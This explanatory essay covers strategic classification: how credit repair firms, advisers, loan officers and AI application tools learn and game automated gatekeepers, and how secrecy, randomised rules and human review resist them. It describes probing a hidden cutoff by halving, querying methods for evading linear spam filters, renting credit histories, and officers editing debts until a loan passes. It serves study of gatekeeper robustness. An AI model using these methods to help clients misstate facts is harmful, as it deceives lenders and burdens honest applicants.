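# How professional intermediaries learn to steer automated gatekeepers, and what keeps the gatekeepers robust

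## Gatekeepers, clients and the intermediaries between them

An automated gatekeeper is a rule, model or other automated process that decides who gets something or who gets checked. Gatekeepers pick tax returns for audit, rank web pages, grant or refuse loans, and sort CVs. People often reach these systems through an intermediary, which is a person, firm or tool that prepares cases for many clients and presents them to a gatekeeper. Examples include tax preparers, search optimisation firms, immigration and admissions consultants, credit repair companies, and AI tools that write job applications.

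A client usually deals with the gatekeeper once, or once a year, while an intermediary returns every week with a new case and a record of how the earlier ones went. Cross-case knowledge is what the intermediary learns from that record. An adviser may use it to help a deserving client present an honest case properly, or to get an undeserving client through. Either use creates a problem for the organisation that runs the gatekeeper, because a rule that works well on applicants acting alone may work badly on an adviser who has seen two hundred decisions.

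### Renting a credit history

Credit scoring in the United States has all three parties. A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay the next loan, based on their record of borrowing and repaying. The best known comes from the company FICO. The gatekeeper is the score combined with the lender's cutoff, the score above which an applicant passes. The client is the borrower, and the intermediaries are credit repair firms, which charge people to help raise their scores.

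A cardholder can add an "authorised user" to an account, someone who may spend on the card but owes nothing if the bill goes unpaid. Since 1975 federal rules have required lenders to consider such accounts when the user is the cardholder's spouse, because women had complained that joint accounts were recorded only under their husbands' names. Lenders reported every authorised user to the credit bureaus, which keep the records, without marking who was a spouse, so the designers of credit scores could not tell spouses from other users.

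Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, describe the trade that grew out of this. From 2007, firms charged people to join a stranger's old, well-kept card account and passed part of the fee to the stranger. The account's years of punctual payments then appeared on the client's credit record, though the client received neither a card nor the account number. The three Federal Reserve economists simulated the effect on a national sample of credit records and found potentially large score gains, especially for people with thin or short histories, with no gain in true creditworthiness.

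A credit adviser could have done two other things for the same client. One is to explain the rules: late payments hurt, an old account helps, and so does using only a small part of the card limit. The other is improvement, which means changing the quality that the gatekeeper is trying to measure, so that the client deserves a better result. A client who pays off debts and stops missing bills really is a safer borrower. Renting a history is manipulation: it changes the data that reaches the gatekeeper and leaves the quality where it was. (Getting a false entry corrected also changes only the data, but it brings the record closer to the truth, so it belongs with honest help.)

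Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, give the example of an insurer that estimates health from a fitness tracker. A customer who starts to exercise has improved, while one who straps the tracker to the dog has manipulated the estimate. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) puts the same distinction in causal terms. Improvement changes both the decision and the true quality, while gaming, the usual word for manipulation in this literature, changes only the decision.

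Manipulation need not be illegal. Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" neutrally, for everything from shrewd planning to lying on a tax return. Aggressive optimisation breaks no law, but it doesn't change the quality being assessed either. It can be hard to tell whether that quality has changed. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when a would-be home buyer starts using a credit card and dutifully paying it off, on the grounds that this does not make the person more responsible. That seems harsh to me, because two years of punctual payments do give a lender some information.

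Explaining how a decision works helps people both to earn the right qualifications honestly and to fake them, as *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) notes.

### The basic model

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their data in response to the rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the field its standard model, a game with two moves. The designer of the gatekeeper goes first and publishes a rule f, where f(z) is 1 if a case with features z passes and 0 if it fails. (The original uses +1 and −1, which changes nothing of substance.) Then the applicant, whose real features are x, decides what to present. Turning x into z has a manipulation cost c(x, z), in money, effort or risk. If passing is worth v, the applicant presents

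$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \big[\, v \cdot f(z) - c(x, z) \,\big]$$

that is, whichever z makes the value of the decision minus the cost of getting there as large as possible.

An applicant who already passes changes nothing. One who fails looks for the cheapest z that passes, and moves there if the cost is below v. Suppose the cutoff is 60, passing is worth 20, and each extra point costs 2. Everyone who starts between 50 and 60 will then raise their score to 60, and the gatekeeper will pass them even though its designer meant to refuse them. A designer who knows the cost can move the cutoff to 70, which is the basic idea behind rules trained to expect manipulation. The right people then get in, but those who start between 60 and 70 must pay to look better than they are.

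Hardt and colleagues illustrate the danger with school admissions. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so the number of books usefully predicts their performance until a school starts using it for admissions, because parents can then fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that every change an applicant makes is manipulation. Newer work such as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops this assumption and allows both manipulation and improvement. The second is that the applicant knows f fully. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) calls this assumption useful for studying the worst case but far from the truth in practice, and finds no agreed model of what applicants do with partial knowledge.

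### What an intermediary adds

Intermediaries can supply much of that missing knowledge. The simplest way to learn an unpublished rule is to copy people who succeeded. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) models applicants who do this by shifting their profiles towards those of similar people with approvals. An intermediary can copy successful applicants far more systematically.

An intermediary sees many outcomes and can combine them to infer how the gatekeeper decides (pooling). It can also submit or vary cases to learn from the responses (probing). And it spreads the cost of learning across its clients. If working out a rule costs 1,000 dollars and passing is worth 200 dollars, no lone applicant will bother, but a firm with 500 clients can do it for 2 dollars per client. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, by the legal scholar Galanter, makes the classic argument that such repeat players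 have advantages in court over parties who appear only once.

British driving tests are a small example with a human gatekeeper. In *Real driving experience for learners* (2010), the Driving Standards Agency announced that it would stop publishing the routes examiners use, so that the test would be more like real driving. *St Albans*, a page on a driving-lessons site, still lists recent routes at that town's test centre turn by turn, with a warning to treat them as a rough guide. Unlike a learner who takes the test once, a business that deals with many learners can compile such a list.

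Secrecy protects a rule less well against intermediaries than against individuals. Hardt and colleagues already regarded it as a weak defence, since outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. Geary and Gouk (2025) found in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that hiding a fixed rule stops helping the gatekeeper once applicants pool even a few observations.

However, Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game an algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Knowing a rule does not help someone who cannot change the features it depends on, and Bambauer and Zarsky list education, employment and postcode among the features that are hard to change. I think this is right for many rules when applicants act alone, but intermediaries can lower the cost c(x, z) as well as discover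 f. For example, an applicant cannot open a ten-year-old card account this week, but the firms of 2007 sold access to existing ones.

### Seven clients and a hidden cutoff

A gatekeeper might pass every case that scores above a secret cutoff between 0 and 100. An applicant who presents 50 and fails learns only that the cutoff is 50 or higher. An adviser with seven clients can present each one at the midpoint of the range where the cutoff could still lie. If the cutoff is 66, the seven cases go as follows.

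| Client | Score presented | Result | Cutoff lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | fail | 50 and 100 |
| 2 | 75 | pass | 50 and 75 |
| 3 | 62.5 | fail | 62.5 and 75 |
| 4 | 68.8 | pass | 62.5 and 68.8 |
| 5 | 65.6 | fail | 65.6 and 68.8 |
| 6 | 67.2 | pass | 65.6 and 67.2 |
| 7 | 66.4 | pass | 65.6 and 66.4 |

Each answer halves the range, so seven answers shrink it from 100 points to 100/2⁷, or about 0.8. From the eighth client on, the adviser can present everyone at 66.4, less than one point above the cutoff. Clients 1, 3 and 5 were rejected while the adviser was finding the cutoff.

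Advisers learn the cutoff quickly mainly by probing. An adviser who only watched clients present whatever scores they happened to have would learn much more slowly. If the scores and the cutoff fall evenly at random across the scale, seven cases leave an average gap of about 22 points around the cutoff, and narrowing it to 0.8 takes about 250 cases.

The example assumes a fixed rule. If the operator instead drew a rule at random from a known set for each decision, the seven answers would refer to different cutoffs, and the adviser could learn the odds but never a single safe score. The example also assumes that the adviser can set each client's score at will. Real clients already have scores, which take effort or money to change, and an adviser who holds a strong client down to 50 as an experiment is betraying that client. The feedback must also be honest and clear. One false answer at the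 first step makes simple halving search the wrong half of the scale from then on. Feedback from tax audits is even less clear, because silence may mean only that nobody has looked yet.

### Language models as intermediaries

A language model is an AI system that learns to read and write from very large amounts of text. It can rewrite a CV, draft a visa letter or advise on a loan application, and one model can do this for millions of people. That makes it an intermediary, even when no professional is involved.

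Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested the advice of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on 1,000 simulated applicants in each of five settings. Without access to the scoring rule, the models had to say how each applicant should divide effort among features such as education and computer skills. In hiring, GPT-5's advice raised the average score by 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for simulated applicants who responded to the rule itself, as in the standard model. Nearly all of GPT-5's gain counted as real improvement in the simulation.

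For loans, by contrast, applicants who responded to the rule gained 0.095, while those who followed GPT-5 gained 0.002. The first group put the most effort into taking on more real-estate loans, which raised their score but left their ability to repay almost unchanged. GPT-5 put almost no effort there, probably because general knowledge is a poor guide to the quirks of a particular rule. Cross-case knowledge reveals those quirks, but a language model doesn't acquire it by writing many applications unless someone records which ones succeeded and feeds the results back. A company that sells an application tool is well placed to do this.

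### Four questions for every case

An intermediary may get an exact score from the gatekeeper within seconds, a bare yes or no after months, or no answer at all. The firms that rented out card accounts needed little of this feedback, because the treatment of authorised users followed from a public regulation.

An intermediary may improve the client's real quality, change how a true case is presented, or falsify the facts. Only the last is fraud, and a single firm may do all three for different clients.

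Bambauer and Zarsky list gatekeepers' usual countermeasures: publishing less, using more data, changing the model often, and relying on features that are harder to alter. Operators can also take action against the intermediary, and FICO did some of both. Duque-Ribeiro, in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*, reports that the company redesigned its FICO 8 score to resist rented accounts and helped the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, win a case against the firm RCA Credit Services. The trial concerned RCA's promise to lift scores into the 700s. FICO's simulations showed that adding good accounts to low-scoring records rarely did so quickly, which fits the Federal Reserve finding that the big gains went to people with short records.

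Clients lose money if they buy a credit-score boost that never comes, and lenders lose money if it does. Money (2026) reports a study by researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison of young adults who had been added to relatives' credit cards, which is similar to renting access to an account but free and lawful. Their scores were about 30 points higher than those of others their age, and they were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind on payments than people who had reached the same score unaided. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) points out that when many people use the same trick it stands out, and the audits that follow burden everyone, including applicants who never used it.

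## A controlled test of secrecy against advisers who share results

Operators keep a rule secret in the hope that nobody can tailor a case to it. Whether that works depends on how quickly outsiders can infer the rule from its decisions, and on what applicants do while they are still guessing, because a wrong guess can spoil the data as badly as a right one. Theorists have studied how outsiders infer a rule since at least 2005, and Geary and Gouk have now used simulations to test secrecy against applicants who share their results.

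### Learning a rule from its decisions

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies how a spammer could get past an email filter by sending test messages to an account behind it. The filters are linear, meaning that each feature of a message, such as a particular word, has a weight, and the filter blocks the message if the weights of its features add up to more than a threshold. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, then tries to find a message that passes with as few changes to the sales pitch as possible. This takes less knowledge of the filter than copying all of it would.

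When features can take any value, the spammer uses a more elaborate version of the seven-client search for a hidden cutoff. The spammer changes the blocked case one feature at a time to match the passing one until the result flips, which shows that the last feature changed has some weight. By repeatedly halving the range between that feature's blocked and passing values, the spammer finds a case right beside the threshold, then moves a fixed step away so that the distance to the threshold is known. The spammer then varies each other feature until the result flips again, which reveals its relative weight. The easiest way to pass is to change only the feature with the most weight relative to the difficulty of changing it. The number of tests grows moderately with the number of features (as a polynomial).

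The search is cruder for words, because each word is either present or absent. The spammer starts with a message that passes, then undoes its changes one by one and replaces pairs of changes with single ones, as long as the message still passes. If every change counts equally, the final message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes.

Lowd and Meek tried the second method on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the runs that got started, it found a message within 17% of the lowest possible cost. With a list of 1,000 words to try, the median number of tests was between 9,000 and 25,000. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, it was 119,000 for one filter and 261,000 for the other. A spammer can send that many messages, but an adviser can't file that many real clients' cases. However, an adviser usually faces far fewer features than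 the 290,000 in these filters, and knows a good deal about them in advance.

An attacker can also sometimes get past a rule without learning it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) gives methods for finding a passing case that is nearly as close as possible to the one the attacker wants, under a family of rules that outsiders generally can't reconstruct efficiently.

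Advisers often have no test results, only records of past clients and what happened to them. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that such records can be enough to learn the gatekeeper's rule. If the operator learned the rule efficiently by running a learning method on data, an outsider can learn it efficiently by running the same method on the rule's decisions. The outsider's task is easier because a rule that fits those decisions perfectly is certain to exist. The theorem assumes that the outsider sees the same features as the operator. It guarantees a good match only on ordinary cases, and a manipulator may want to present an unusual one.

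### Applicants who guess wrongly

Even a small error in an applicant's estimate of the rule can make the gatekeeper less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the gatekeeper's error rate when applicants respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one. As in the basic model, the gatekeeper has already raised its cutoff to allow for manipulation. The raised cutoff treats deserving applicants correctly only if those just below it know how much they need to raise their scores. When they have to guess, some stop short and others don't try, so the gatekeeper refuses people it would have passed under a published rule.

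Ghalme and colleagues compared hidden and published lending rules in a simulation using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Applicants could adjust six features, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. When each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed a published rule failed the hidden one. When each had seen 4,096 decisions, the loss was still about 4 points. In one simulated case drawn from Prosper's social network, a borrower would have got the loan with her true figures. Nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her figures and was turned down.

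A good adviser with many files could have told her to leave the figures alone. Secrecy therefore makes both honest advice and manipulation more valuable, and it is hardest on people who have neither an adviser nor well-informed friends.

Applicants may also know what the rule used to be, as when universities publish last year's admission cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied applicants who arrive one after another and respond to a weighted average of past rules, each counting γ times as much as the next. Hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1−γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. Under other conditions, the multiplier is the number of true profiles that applicants could turn into the same presented one. This second multiplier arises because, when the rule is published, people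 with no chance of passing don't change their data, so the decision-maker can learn from their true profiles. If the rule is hidden, they may change their data anyway. These are worst-case results for decision-makers who don't randomise, so hiding the rule may harm a typical operator much less.

### Telling part of the truth

An operator can partly disclose a rule by revealing that it is one of several. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show how well this can work. Applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only people at 1.9 or above are qualified. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score by any amount reduces the applicant's net benefit by the same amount.

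If the operator publishes the rule, the best available cutoff is 2. Everyone from 1 upwards then climbs to 2, and the 45% of applicants between 1 and 1.9 pass wrongly. Now suppose the cutoff is still 2, but applicants believe there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Unqualified applicants who can reach 1.8 stop there, because a 10% higher chance of passing isn't worth climbing the last 0.2. Applicants at 1.9 or above have at most 0.1 left to climb, so for them it is worth it. Only the qualified pass, and accuracy rises from 55% to 100%.

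This depends on a belief that a single refusal at 1.8 would disprove. Once a client who was refused at that score tells the others, everyone knows that the cutoff is 2, and accuracy returns to 55%.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume more cautious applicants, who change their data only if the change gets them past every rule on the published list. In their example, a firm announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Someone who could cram for only one topic may not bother, while a candidate who is already good at both has little to fear. On artificial data that suits the method, accuracy was 88.4% with one published rule designed to withstand manipulation, 94.5% with a list of two and 99.2% with a list of three. Longer lists also discourage deserving applicants, so they aren't always better. Being vague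 only about the cutoff, while publishing the scoring formula, helps less. It has the same effect as making manipulation harder or easier, and can't raise accuracy above what the operator would get if nobody manipulated their data.

In both designs the operator still uses one fixed rule, which leaves something for advisers to find out.

### Pooling results against a hidden tree

Geary and Gouk tested that weakness directly. Their applicants are rows from three public datasets: 984 card transactions, about half of them fraudulent; 16,714 borrowers' records from a competition called Give Me Some Credit; and 20,640 records of house prices. The rules are small decision trees, which pass or fail a case based on a few yes-or-no questions about its features. With trees, it is possible to compute exactly which change would get each applicant a pass with the least effort.

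The operator holds six candidate trees and uses one of them throughout. Depending on the condition, it names the tree, names a few candidates that include it, or reveals nothing beyond the six candidates. Applicants arrive one at a time. Each makes the change that looks best given the group's current beliefs about which tree is in use, gets a decision and reports it to everyone else. The simulation makes 5% of the reports wrong, and the group updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Geary and Gouk ran the simulation 20 times, varying the order of arrival.

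With few reports in the pool, the hidden tree did at least as well as the best published alternative, a randomised rule described below. On the card data, its accuracy fell within 100 reports to what the operator would have got by publishing the tree. The hidden trees did even better at first on the other two datasets, but lost their advantage there too. On the house data, the group never identified the tree. The group's belief in any one candidate stopped at around 30%, because the decisions did not distinguish some trees from others. This didn't protect the operator, since applicants only needed to know what would pass.

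Secrecy helped at first in this test, but in the Prosper simulation it hurt the lender most when applicants knew least. The results probably differ because Geary and Gouk's operator accounts for applicants' uncertainty when it picks its tree, while the Prosper lender used a rule built for applicants who knew everything.

Geary and Gouk also tested Hikri and Rosenfeld's cautious applicants. On the card data, these applicants eventually found the tree by watching. On the other two datasets, watching taught them nothing, because nobody presented a case on which the remaining candidate trees disagreed. When Geary and Gouk let one applicant in twenty present a case chosen to split the candidate trees, regardless of cost, the operator's advantage collapsed on those datasets too.

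The figure of 100 reports shouldn't be applied directly to real gatekeepers. The simulated applicants knew from the start that the rule was one of six trees, knew how often reports were wrong, and faced an operator who never retrained. Real advisers start out knowing much less. Those facing the undisclosed Italian audit rule, covered in a later section, had no list of possible rules. But a busy firm can collect 100 outcomes quickly.

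### Drawing the rule by lot

The experiment's randomised rule makes a new choice between two published trees for each decision, with equal probability. In Geary and Gouk's model, a pass counts as +1 and a refusal as −1, so turning a refusal into a pass is worth 2.

Suppose both trees would refuse an applicant who values passing at 2, and that beating either tree costs 1.5 and beating both costs 3. Against one fixed tree, the applicant manipulates and passes, because the gain of 2 exceeds the cost of 1.5. If the tree is drawn at random with equal odds, beating only one gives a half chance of passing, which is worth 1 and costs 1.5. Beating both guarantees a gain of 2 but costs 3, so the applicant does best to change nothing.

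Geary and Gouk call this deterrence. With other costs, the draw can also work through dilution, where the applicant still manipulates but gets only half the benefit, or through settling, where someone who already passes one tree accepts an even chance. Here is one set of numbers for each.

| Effect | Cost of beating one tree | Cost of beating both | Against a fixed tree | Against an even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
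| Deterrence | 1.5 for either | 3 | manipulates, passes | changes nothing, fails |
| Dilution | 0.5 for either | 3 | manipulates, passes | beats one tree, passes half the time |
| Settling | 0 for the first, 1.5 for the second | 1.5 | manipulates if the second tree is in use, passes | changes nothing, passes half the time |

All three effects work the same way on deserving and undeserving applicants. A qualified person who needs a small change to pass may give up or lose on the draw. The draw improves accuracy only if the people it holds back are mostly undeserving, so the operator needs two accurate trees that applicants would have to beat in different ways.

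Vorobeychik and Li had reached a related conclusion about outsiders who try to copy a randomised choice between two rules. An outsider's best single guess is wrong in Δ·min(p, 1−p) of cases, where Δ is the share of cases on which the two rules disagree and p is the probability of using the first. This error is largest when the operator uses each rule half the time, but it is zero if the rules never disagree. Two good rules trained on plenty of data tend to become alike, which limits the protection in practice. In their basic model, the operator should usually either draw evenly or always use the more accurate rule.

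In Geary and Gouk's data, the best pair of trees beat the best fixed tree by 0.13 in accuracy on the card data, 0.08 on the borrowers' records and 0.15 on the house data. Guessing would score 0.5 on this scale. Each figure is the largest gain across manipulation costs, from a single split of the dataset. Larger gains may be possible, since the search covered only 2,000 randomly chosen pairs. Drawing from more than two trees added little.

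The gains appeared only at intermediate manipulation costs. When the cost is very high, nobody manipulates, so there is no manipulation for the draw to prevent. When it is very low, everyone can get past both trees, and the accuracy of either method falls to 0.5. On the borrowers' records, the pair did slightly worse than the fixed tree at one cost.

Pooling did little damage to the randomised rule. Once the group had worked out the odds, it had nothing more to learn, and accuracy settled at or near that of the openly published draw (within 0.05 on the borrowers' and house data). *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, 2026) gives theoretical support. It compares a randomised learning method with the best fixed rule in hindsight when manipulating applicants arrive one by one. The method's extra mistakes can be kept to growing only with the square root of the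 number of cases, the same rate as in ordinary learning without manipulation.

### Where the draw may fail

Geary and Gouk assume that every applicant faces the same manipulation cost and that the operator knows it. This is doubtful when intermediaries are involved, because part of what they sell is a lower cost. Suppose an adviser reduces the cost of beating one tree in the worked example from 1.5 to 0.9, and of beating both from 3 to 1.8. Beating both trees is worth 2 to the client, so the client would now do it and pass every time. The draw would still protect the operator against people acting alone, but not against the adviser's clients. Three datasets and a set of simulated applicants can't show how often real costs fall in the range where the draw helps.

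The draw also treats identical applicants differently, which the law may forbid, as Braverman and Garg (2020) point out in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. Podimata describes the resulting policy dilemma, in which the most accurate rule may be one that an operator can't lawfully use. Geary and Gouk reply that a fixed rule hardened against manipulation is unfair too, because its operator knows it will refuse some deserving people, often those least able to manipulate. Their draw at least involves no secrecy, which may satisfy a legal duty of transparency. A refused applicant may still find it hard to accept that someone with the same record passed.

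The operator may also be tempted not to hold the draw. In an example from Braverman and Garg, scores run from 1 to 100, people with 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of the value of passing. A fixed cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, but people at 50 and 51 have to pay to reach it. A lottery can avoid this expense. If the chance of passing rises by a third per point, from zero at 48 to certainty at 51, no extra point is worth buying and everyone presents their true score. But the operator can then see who is qualified, and would be more accurate if it dropped the lottery and passed everyone with 50 or more. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomised rule that is more accurate than every fixed rule gives the operator this kind of temptation.

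If applicants expect the operator to give in, they have reason to manipulate again. Geary and Gouk therefore suggest that the draws may need auditing or a public source of randomness that anyone can check. Intermediaries could help, because a firm with several hundred outcomes would probably notice if the operator never seemed to use a tree it claimed to use half the time.

The model gives each applicant one decision. If an adviser can file the same case again and the operator draws again, a client who beats one tree has a one-in-two chance of passing the first time and a seven-in-eight chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The operator could prevent this by drawing once per applicant and reusing the result for later attempts, but a persistent applicant would then have a fixed rule to learn.

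## Loan officers who re-entered applications until the model said yes

At one large European bank, loan officers in the branches entered each customer's details into a rating model, which approved or rejected the application for a consumer loan. An officer who disagreed with the decision couldn't overrule it, but the bank let officers change the details and resubmit the same application without limit, which is the easiest way to probe a fixed rule.

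Lenders adopted credit-scoring models partly to keep officers' judgement and sales targets from lowering standards. The economist Inderst used a theoretical model to argue that credit scoring would let banks give officers strong sales incentives without harming the quality of approvals. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, had one bank's records to check this. The bank's official systems kept only the last version of each application, but a risk-management system archived every version, and officers were generally unaware of it. The archive held 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010, which officers had scored 442,255 times. At least half the applications were scored only once, but one was scored 69 times.

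### Intermediaries on the bank's payroll

These officers were bank employees, not advisers hired by customers, but they did an intermediary's work. The bank paid them a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one step better, so officers gained much more from getting a customer past the cutoff than from raising their rating further. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least once a week.

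Probing was easy for loan officers because they worked inside the bank. The adviser in the seven-client example had to let three clients fail to find the cutoff, while a loan officer could have the same customer rejected several times in a few minutes and still get them the loan. The customer didn't pay for this service and may not have known about it. The bank also set its officers' pay and could have read the log of their attempts, powers it would not have over outside advisers. The study is therefore good evidence of what people do when probing is easy, but weaker evidence of how often outside advisers probe.

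### From 23,000 euros of debt to 10,000

The model combined five scores into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). Four came from an outside credit bureau, the customer's age and similar facts, the history of their account, and any earlier loans. The fifth was a financial score based on the income, costs, assets and liabilities that the officer typed in. The bank accepted ratings of 14 or better until the end of 2008, then tightened the cutoff to 11 because of the financial crisis but left the officers' sales targets unchanged.

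On 4 May 2009 an officer entered an application for 4,000 euros from a customer who owed 23,000 euros and earned 1,900 a month. The rating was 12, which meant refusal. Eleven minutes later the officer raised the income to 1,950, which wasn't enough, and then cut the debts to 10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer rejected that version by hand and entered debts of 19,000, but the rating went back to 12. Within a minute the officer changed the debts back to 10,000 and the loan was approved.

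A single file rarely shows whether an officer was correcting a typing error or committing fraud, so Berg and colleagues looked for patterns across all the files.

### A jump that moved with the cutoff

The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold. Weak applications might need more attempts for innocent reasons, such as messier paperwork, but then the number of attempts should rise gradually as ratings get worse. If it jumps at the exact rating where the bank stops lending, the cutoff is the likely cause.

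| | Cutoff 14 (2008) | Cutoff 11 (from 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts, first rating exactly at the cutoff | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts, first rating one step too low | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults, loans approved at the cutoff after one or two attempts | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| Defaults, loans approved at the cutoff after more than two attempts | 12.1% | 10.1% |

The number of attempts jumped at the cutoff, and the jump moved when the bank moved the cutoff. While 12 was a passing rating, officers scored applications that first received a 12 an average of 1.93 times. Once 12 was a failing rating, the average rose to 2.76. The average hardly changed for first ratings from 1 to 10, which passed throughout. Officers made fewer attempts on most of the very weak applications after the change, presumably because these were now too far from the cutoff to rescue. After allowing for differences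 between customers, loans and officers, Berg and colleagues found about 30% more attempts when the first rating was a fail.

Officers mostly edited the figures they controlled. Among applications that failed at first, the financial score rose clearly between the first and last attempts, while the other four scores barely moved. The average ratio of assets to liabilities went from 41% to 58%. About 16% of these applications eventually passed. Officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that nobody in the branch could edit. They also couldn't change the credit bureau's score, which credit repair firms try to raise by disputing entries.

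### Typing errors or manipulation

Extra attempts don't prove manipulation, because an honest officer would also look for mistakes mainly in applications that had failed. But corrected figures should be at least as accurate as the originals, so if officers were only fixing errors, loans with many attempts should default no more often than other loans with the same final rating.

Loans whose applications were entered more than once defaulted more often in their first 12 months, as the table shows, but the gap was clear only at the cutoff. At a rating of 11, the gap was about 1.1 percentage points when the cutoff was 14, which could be due to chance, and 2.3 points once the cutoff became 11. Across all loans, after controls, the default rate rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points as the number of attempts went from one to between two and three. That rise is 12 to 16% of the average default rate of 2.5%.

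Loans defaulted more often when the officer had spent less time on each attempt. They also defaulted more often when the officer had lowered the debts or costs entered for the customer, but not when the officer had raised the income or assets. Extra income needs a document to prove it, but an officer can leave out a debt. The first rating predicted defaults and the later change in rating did not, so the edits added little information about the customer.

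Officers also seem to have learned across cases. Those who had run more scoring attempts in the previous three months made loans that defaulted more often, even after controlling for the number of attempts on the loan itself. Berg and colleagues think that experienced officers knew which changes would work and needed fewer tries. Alternatively, busy officers may have checked less carefully.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the published version of the study, reports that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity, its profit relative to shareholders' capital, by 1.5 percentage points. Some customers also ended up with debts that the bank's own rule would have prevented.

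### What happens when a bank starts paying for volume

All the officers at the European bank had a bonus of this kind, so the data can't show how they would have behaved on a plain salary. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied one of the largest American commercial banks, which in 2005 cut the salaries of only about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. The bank chose the officers by which of two old personnel systems their branch used, and the two groups' applications and decisions did not differ significantly in the year before the change.

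The bank hoped that its officers would find new customers. They brought in no more applications, and no better ones, but the number of loans rose by 31% and the average loan by 15%. Defaults rose by 24%, according to the published study. Controlling for differences between officers, industries and months gives a rise of 28% (1.2 percentage points on a base of 4.3%), the headline figure in the first draft. In early 2006 the bank's risk managers recommended ending the scheme, and the bank returned everyone to a fixed salary.

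Unlike the European officers, these officers had the authority to use their own impressions of a customer. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that under volume pay the officers overlooked bad impressions and approved whatever looked good on paper. This is a different fault from re-entering a customer's debts, and the evidence that officers also inflated their ratings is mixed. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), the first draft, reported better internal ratings for borderline borrowers, but the later version found the average rating unchanged.

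The switch also made default harder to predict. Agarwal and Ben-David built a model of default from the bank's 2004 loans. In 2005 it still worked for the salaried officers' loans, but not for those of the officers on volume pay. It failed mostly on unusually large loans. The officers on volume pay lent more than the customer had asked for 17% of the time, against about 3.5% for salaried officers, and the 2004 data included few such loans.

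### A reviewer who gains nothing from the sale

Berg (2014) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications in *Playing the devil's advocate*, all from a major European bank that paid its loan officers by volume and its risk managers a fixed salary. Officers could approve safer loans alone, but riskier ones went to a risk manager in another office, who made the final decision from the file without meeting the customer. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work. The risk manager refused the application because it included no renovation costs and the couple's income left no room for any.

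In May 2009 the bank extended this review to more loans. Mortgages for 90 to 100% of the property's value now needed a risk manager's approval if they were rated 6, 7 or 8, but not if they were rated 1 to 5. Before the change, 9.4% of loans rated 5 and 14.2% of loans rated 6 defaulted within two years. Afterwards the figures were 4.4% and 2.5%, so the loans with the worse rating defaulted less often. Defaults fell everywhere as the economy recovered, but they fell much further among loans newly subject to review. Berg estimates that review cut the odds of default by about 60 to 65%.

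Review also reduced lending. Of the applications that needed it, 28% became loans, compared with 43% of the others. Berg roughly estimates that the refused loans would have defaulted about four times as often as the accepted ones, and that the bank would probably have lost money on them. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed. Berg found no sign that their greater experience explained the effect of review, and attributes the effect to their different incentives.

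Some officers changed figures to keep an application out of review. Berg could see the original entries, and correcting for this lowered the estimated effect from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9 and made it less statistically certain. Officers can also learn what human reviewers tend to miss. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found that small-business loan officers who faced internal review proposed inflated ratings, which the reviewers only partly reversed. Experienced officers used what they had learned across cases to inflate the parts of the rating that reviewers corrected least often.

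### Other remedies

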